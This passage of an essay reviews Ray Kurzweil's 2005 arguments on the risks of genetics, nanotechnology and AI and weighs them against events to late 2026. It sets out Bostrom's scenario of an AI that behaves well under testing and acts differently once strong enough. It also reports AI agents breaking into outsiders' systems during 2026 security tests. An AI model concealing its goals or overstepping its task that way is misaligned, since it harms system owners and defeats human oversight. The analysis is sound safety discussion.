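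He inferred from this that only a worldwide totalitarian state could enforce a broad ban, and that even such a state would make the dangers worse. The least responsible people would continue the work underground, while the scientists who might have developed defenses would no longer have the tools.

Kurzweil proposed fine-grained relinquishment combined with a large investment in defense. He endorsed the guidelines of the Foresight Institute, founded by Drexler and Christine Peterson, which forbid artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment, but he wanted exceptions for the nanobot immune system and for interstellar probes. He asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year, to go first to antiviral drugs, and wanted random blood testing around the world to catch new pathogens early. He accepted short, specific moratoriums like the one on gene splicing in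 1975, which lasted ten months and ended in agreed safety rules. He also wanted faster approval of new treatments, arguing that regulation slows the people who develop defenses but not terrorists.

Parts of this program are hard to reconcile with his warning about totalitarianism. Kurzweil wanted the police and intelligence agencies to have the most powerful surveillance technology. He expected that by the 2020s people would have software running in their bodies and brains, and that governments would sometimes have "a legitimate need" to monitor it. He called the potential for abuse obvious and hoped for a middle road. But a state able to read the software in its citizens' brains would have more power over them than Joy's laboratory inspectors would, so Kurzweil's surveillance policy, like relinquishment, threatens freedom.

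In a 2000 reply to Joy's essay, John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid argued that Joy and technological optimists such as Kurzweil focused on technology and overlooked how society resists some inventions and reshapes others. They cited the public opposition that had held back genetically modified crops.

Kurzweil's chapter contains more evidence for this view than he seems to have noticed. He complains that activists delayed Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent blindness from vitamin A deficiency, by at least five years. He also describes transplant surgeons' moratorium on using animal organs. He may be right that these delays did harm, but they happened in open societies, which shows that development can be restricted a good deal without tyranny. They held up particular products and did not end whole fields, so his doubts about permanent broad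 bans stand.

### The precedent of computer viruses

Kurzweil's main evidence that defense can keep up is the computer virus, a self-replicating program that did not exist a few decades earlier. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Instead, programmers developed defenses against each new virus, and the damage remained small compared with the benefits of computers. They did this in an industry with almost no regulation, and Kurzweil thought that keeping knowledge about viruses secret would have slowed them down.

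Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He replied that this strengthens his case, because most virus writers would not write them if they expected deaths, and because society would respond much more seriously to a lethal threat. The first reason may well be true of pranksters, but it has little bearing on the attackers who worried him most, who want to kill and may not mind dying.

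A deeper problem with the comparison is that programmers learned to fight viruses by suffering attacks and then repairing the damage. They could restore a machine from a backup and send a fix to millions of others within days. Earlier in the same chapter, Kurzweil says that "we cannot rely on trial-and-error approaches" to dangers that could end humanity. A record of many small failures shows that defenders learn, but it is little evidence that they would survive the first large one.

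Kurzweil blames regulation for most of the difference in speed between software and medicine. Removing some regulation would surely save time, but trials in people would still be slow, and manufacturers would still have to produce billions of doses of a vaccine.

### No defense against hostile AI

Kurzweil did not claim that the precedent covers strong AI, and wrote that "inherently there will be no absolute protection" against it. He believed that a greater intelligence would always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one, and the broadcast architecture restrains nanobots only because they are not intelligent.

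He hoped instead that AI would share human values. He expected many companies to develop it in small steps, each of which would have to win acceptance in an open market, so products that people disliked would fail. People would also build AI into their institutions and eventually into their bodies and brains, until it reflected their values "because it will be us." He therefore thought the best preparation was to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in the society of the day, though he admitted that this was vague.

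Kurzweil quotes the central objection from Yudkowsky, who was already writing about how to build what he called friendly AI. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can withdraw an AI that improves itself, so its designers have to "get it right the first time." Markets correct mistakes after customers have suffered from them, which is too late if the first serious mistake cannot be undone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom strengthened the objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI could combine high intelligence with almost any goal, and that one with harmful goals would have good reason to behave well while people could still switch it off. It would sell well and pass its tests, and would act differently only once it was strong enough. Market acceptance at each earlier step would then be no evidence of how the AI would behave at that point.

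Kurzweil's best defense is his slow timetable. If machines need most of the 2030s to get from the human level to far beyond it, people may see early signs of trouble while the systems are still weak enough to correct, though this helps only if the systems cannot hide those signs. His hope that AI "will be us" also has a timing problem, because he expected strong AI some fifteen years before the full merger, and in that time machines could surpass people without yet being part of them. He also acknowledged, at the end of his list of proposals, that people do not agree on what their values should be.

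### Common ground, and later views

By 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed more than their reputations suggested. Joy told Kurzweil in an email that he had never meant broad relinquishment and that readers should stress the words "too dangerous." He wanted, for example, a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology and an agreement among scientists not to publish the genomes of pathogens on the internet. Kurzweil supported both, apart from his two exceptions. Joy was by then a venture capitalist whose investments included nanotechnology for renewable energy.

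A test of the second example came that October, when scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and the US government put its full genome in a public database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) reported on October 9 that Kurzweil called this "extremely dangerous" and wanted the data removed. Eight days later he and Joy made the case together in the *New York Times*. In the passages that the Foresight Institute reprinted, they asked for international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications, and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defenses against natural and engineered viruses.

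The article combined Joy's remedy with Kurzweil's, but it fits poorly with Kurzweil's argument from computer viruses, in which he credits the defenders' success to the free flow of knowledge. A flu genome is useful to vaccine researchers as well as to attackers. Kurzweil could reply that a secret is worth keeping when attackers would gain more from it than defenders. That rule is reasonable, but it requires judging each case separately, and in this case the judgment came after the genome was public.

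In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Kurzweil did not sign it. He thought the criterion was too vague, expected laboratories that paused to fall behind those that refused, and did not want to delay benefits in fields such as medicine. As in 2005, he preferred narrower measures aimed at particular risks.

Kurzweil's view of the technical problem had changed more. In 2005 he had written that no purely technical strategy could work. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he was cautiously optimistic that technical research would contribute to safety, though he still expected people to merge with the machines. The book distinguishes between AI that people misuse, AI whose designers give it the wrong goal, and AI that learns harmful ways of pursuing the right goal. It also describes safety research methods, including one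 in which AI systems debate each other so that a human judge can spot the flaws in their arguments.

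## What has happened since 2005

Kurzweil expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s and full nanotechnology to arrive around 2025, a few years before strong AI. The revolutions did not come in that order. By December 2026, AI was on or ahead of his schedule, but nobody had built a molecular assembler. Medicine had produced some of the treatments he described, mostly later than he predicted.

### Genetics, by the book's own examples

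The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first drug based on RNA interference, patisiran, in 2018, twenty years after Andrew Fire and Craig Mello published the mechanism. It treats a rare inherited disease in which a faulty protein builds up in the nerves and heart. Choosing a strand of RNA to block a known gene is fairly easy, but getting the strand through the bloodstream and into the right cells before it broke down was hard. Patisiran's makers packed it in tiny particles of fat that collect in the liver, and the next few drugs of this type also acted in the liver.

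Torcetrapib, a heart drug that Pfizer was spending a billion dollars to test, failed. Its designers meant it to protect the arteries by raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and in a trial of some 15,000 people it raised HDL by about 72 percent. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Kurzweil had written that researchers could now design drugs for "precise missions" at the molecular level. Torcetrapib raised HDL as intended, but it also had the unintended effect of raising blood pressure. Kurzweil was just as hopeful about a synthetic form of HDL that had shrunk arterial plaque within five weeks in a small trial, but a later version did no better than a placebo in patients already taking statins.

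Nobody produced de Grey's rejuvenated mice by 2015. In 2009 researchers found that the drug rapamycin, started late in life, extended the maximum lifespan of mice by 9 percent in males and 14 percent in females. A gene therapy later doubled the remaining life of very old mice, from about nine weeks to about eighteen. In 2005 Kurzweil thought biotechnology could stop and often reverse aging within ten to twenty years. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, reports that Kurzweil now expects this in about a decade, so the goal is hardly any closer after 21 years.

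Kurzweil's forecast about protein folding came true by a different method than he expected. He thought supercomputers would simulate the forces between the atoms. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It is a neural network trained on some 170,000 structures that biologists had already worked out, and it does not simulate the folding process. One of the biggest advances in genetics therefore came from artificial intelligence, which Kurzweil includes under robotics.

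Even so, the record in genetics supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that the slow steps in medicine limit its pace.

### Strong AI without the nanobots

The leading AI models of late 2026 are neural networks trained on conventional chips, largely on text written by people. Their makers did not need nanobots to scan a brain. By 2024, the largest complete wiring diagram published for an adult brain was a fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons. Researchers made it by slicing a dead brain and imaging the slices with an electron microscope. Kurzweil's date therefore depends on his allowance for methods not based on the brain.

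These models can do things that very few people can. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The models are also improving quickly on unfamiliar tasks. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70 percent, or 100 percent in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to figures the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

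The models are less reliable than those scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered at least 96 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question. Strong AI, which Kurzweil defines as covering the whole range of human ability, has probably not arrived. But his date of 2029 looks reasonable, and strong AI may arrive sooner.

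The Turing test, Kurzweil's own standard, may be close to settled. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then choose the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges chose it 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor sets a harder test, in which three judges each question every candidate for two hours.

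Kurzweil has kept his dates for AI. In an interview in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* he says "I still predict 2029" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), though he expects systems that "remind us of AGI" before then. He told Science Friday that it would probably come sooner, but that he was "sticking with" 2045 for the Singularity. His standard for human-level intelligence has changed, though. In 2005 he considered a machine that passed the Turing test comparable to an average educated adult. PC Gamer quotes him as now defining human-level intelligence by the most skilled people in a given field, a level AI had arguably reached in parts of mathematics by late 2026.

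Other people use "singularity" so loosely that their claims are hard to test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity," according to Fortune (2026). In December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity," according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Neither remark describes the merger that Kurzweil forecast. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), the economist John Quiggin, who reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. The comparison doesn't fit mathematics well, because AI is solving problems there that people had failed to solve for decades.

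### Can an assembler work?

Kurzweil's predicted date for nanotechnology was wrong, but that doesn't settle whether molecular assemblers are impossible or just late. Besides his objections about "fat fingers," "sticky fingers" and water, Smalley asked where a nanobot would get its enzymes and how it would detect a damaged one, in the letters published with Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003).

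Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and no roaming nanobots. Conveyors would carry molecules to exact positions, and mechanical arms would press them together. Since only the intended molecules would meet, he expected few unwanted reactions and a rate of around a million steps a second.

Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. For the right reaction, the atoms have to move through a particular series of arrangements, and an arm controls only a few of those movements. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list." Kurzweil, who sided with Drexler, replied that Smalley was treating whatever did not yet exist as impossible, like those who had doubted that heavy machines could fly. That is a fair reply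 to a claim of impossibility, but only experiments could show how many reactions would work reliably.

According to an IEET article, the physicist Richard Jones accepted that living cells prove some radical form of nanotechnology possible, but he doubted that rigid diamond machines were the way to achieve it. *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, sets out the problems in more detail. Atoms on the surface of a very small part tend to rearrange themselves, and some tiny diamond particles develop a graphite-like coating. Heat makes every part flex, including the supports that should hold the others steady. Friction then produces more heat, which makes the rearranging worse. Drexler's motor design was only an outline, and nobody had explained how to get from existing tools to the first working factory.

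Kurzweil anticipated the point about heat in his chapter, arguing that diamond-like parts would be thousands of times more stable than biological ones. In Soft Machines' *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, Jones replied to similar claims. Diamond is stiff in large blocks, he wrote, but machines made of very small pieces would be rather floppy. He also thought a nanobot would be harder to protect than a computer chip. Manufacturers can seal a chip completely because only electrical signals go in and out. A nanobot in the blood would have to take in some molecules while keeping out all water and oxygen. Biological pumps do something similar, but they don't have to be error-free.

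Jones called a fifteen-year timeline for the machines "simply not credible," and he was right, though he did not claim to have proved them impossible. The delay cannot be blamed entirely on physics, however, because hardly anyone tried to build them. The Foresight Institute, reporting on a later interview with Jones, pointed to the lack of substantial work on his questions since 2008. Jones had also expected medicine to gain more from soft particles that carry drugs to diseased cells. The fat particles in patisiran and in the RNA vaccines against covid are examples.

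The experiments needed to test Smalley's argument have begun. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company owned by a banknote printer, works with Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. An ordinary scanning tunneling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface, and its operator seldom knows which atoms are at the end of the tip. CBN's researchers instead attach tool molecules of known shape to the surface and build on the moving probe. In August 2025, one of them announced tools that each hold out a single carbon atom with two hydrogens attached (Somewhereville, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, 2025).

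In 2026 the company added and removed atoms. According to Future Timeline (2026), the tool that adds carbon has a pair of carbon atoms as part of its own structure. The pair bonds to a prepared spot on the silicon, and its bond to the tool breaks as the tool and silicon separate. Drexler had illustrated much the same idea in the 2003 exchange, with a tool that bonds, twists and pulls away. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes using such steps to make a range of carbon and silicon structures that nobody had reported before.

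These results answer the "sticky fingers" objection for at least one useful reaction, and they add to Smalley's list. But Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that the experiments are not a molecular assembler. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. Even at Drexler's million steps a second, a single arm placing two atoms at a time would need about 800 million years to build a gram. A trillion arms would take about seven hours, but something would first have to build the arms. The evidence supports Drexler's view that the chemistry is possible and Jones's view of how long the rest would take.

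### The safer order

AI may now help design the assembler. Sanders reports that Altman listed nanobots among the inventions he expects from AI, though Altman said he had no strong intuition about how soon smarter models could deliver them. If they do, Kurzweil's third revolution, robotics, in which he included AI, will have come before his second, nanotechnology.

Nick Bostrom thought it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that societies should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that defenses against nanotechnology would be in place before many groups could misuse it. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) applied the idea to superintelligence. He argued that a superintelligence that came first and turned out well could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas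 if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and strong AI a 20 percent chance, and that a friendly AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology. The chance of survival is then 80 percent if AI comes first, and 72 percent (90 percent of 80 percent) if nanotechnology does.

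The weak point is the assumption that the danger from AI is the same in both cases. A society that had already learned to control self-replicating machines might have better inspectors, treaties and habits by the time it built strong AI. With these numbers, that experience would have to cut the danger from AI from 20 percent to below about 11 percent for the original order to be safer. That is a large reduction, so Bostrom's comparison is probably right. It gives little comfort, though, because Kurzweil had no further defense against AI, and people now face it without having first learned to control self-replicating machines.

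### What novices can do in a laboratory

Joy feared that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that imitate the steps of building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to work out which materials to request.

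Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent), and more of them got through the early steps of most tasks. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

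So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With the rates they got, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also out of date. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was treating that model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, the one for weapons of known types.

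The result counts against the strong form of Joy's claim, because manual skill mattered and information did not replace it. It is less reassuring about determined people, since five beginners with only the internet for guidance completed the central tasks in about 150 hours, although they were given a laboratory, materials and a simplified set of steps. The trial also excluded people with training like that of the biologist who made the White Plague in Joy's example.

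### Giving up mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and living things use only one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for instance, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognize their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies, like a living version of gray goo.

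The scientists, some of whom had worked toward mirror cells themselves, thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade. They asked funders not to support that goal, but wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue because some could become long-lasting drugs.

The appeal is fine-grained relinquishment as Kurzweil proposed it. It also supports Joy's claim, which his critics often dismissed, that scientists might abandon a line of research before anyone has suffered from it. But this was an easy case, because nobody was selling mirror bacteria and the drugs do not depend on them. The appeal is much weaker evidence that companies would give up something profitable.

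### Defenses, and control of AI

The covid pandemic tested the faster medicine that Kurzweil was counting on. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. American regulators authorized the vaccine that December, after trials very quick by earlier standards. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Kurzweil was right about the speed of design, but a vaccine that takes eleven months to test and authorize would come too late against the kind of virus he feared most.

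The 2026 evidence on computers is more favorable to Kurzweil. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The center said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This fits Kurzweil's claim that defenders can keep up. It also fits Joy's fear, because attackers needed less skill than before and the many organizations without good security practice remain exposed.

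Kurzweil never claimed that such defenses would control strong AI. During security tests in 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into outsiders' computer systems. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

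These events count against Kurzweil's hope that the market would select for safe AI, since the developers were successful companies with popular products. They also somewhat support his slow timetable, because people noticed the behavior in time to study it. They are not evidence about Bostrom's concern, an AI that hides its intentions.

Altman has moved toward a narrow form of relinquishment. Sanders reports that Altman told his interviewers he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong if AI fully took over its own improvement, and that "we are going to need limits." He wanted governments to restrict how far AI can get ahead of human understanding, though he calls himself a natural accelerationist. A limit on self-improvement is the kind of specific restriction that Kurzweil accepted in 2005. It would also reduce the threat from competitors to companies already in the lead, so Altman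 has some self-interest in proposing it.

Kurzweil's answer is still to merge people with machines. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes AI as "a way of us expanding who we are." He advises Subsense, a company that develops links between brains and computers. In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after enough changes to your brain, the person who remains may no longer be you.

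The merger also has a technical problem. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that electronic devices could already exchange signals with neurons without touching them. Jones checked the sources and reported on Soft Machines that one team had grown neurons directly on top of its transistors, and that another had only attached tiny crystals to the surface of nerve cells. Kurzweil expected nanobots to make the connection in a living brain. They have not been built, and AI has advanced faster than the technology that was supposed to merge it with people.
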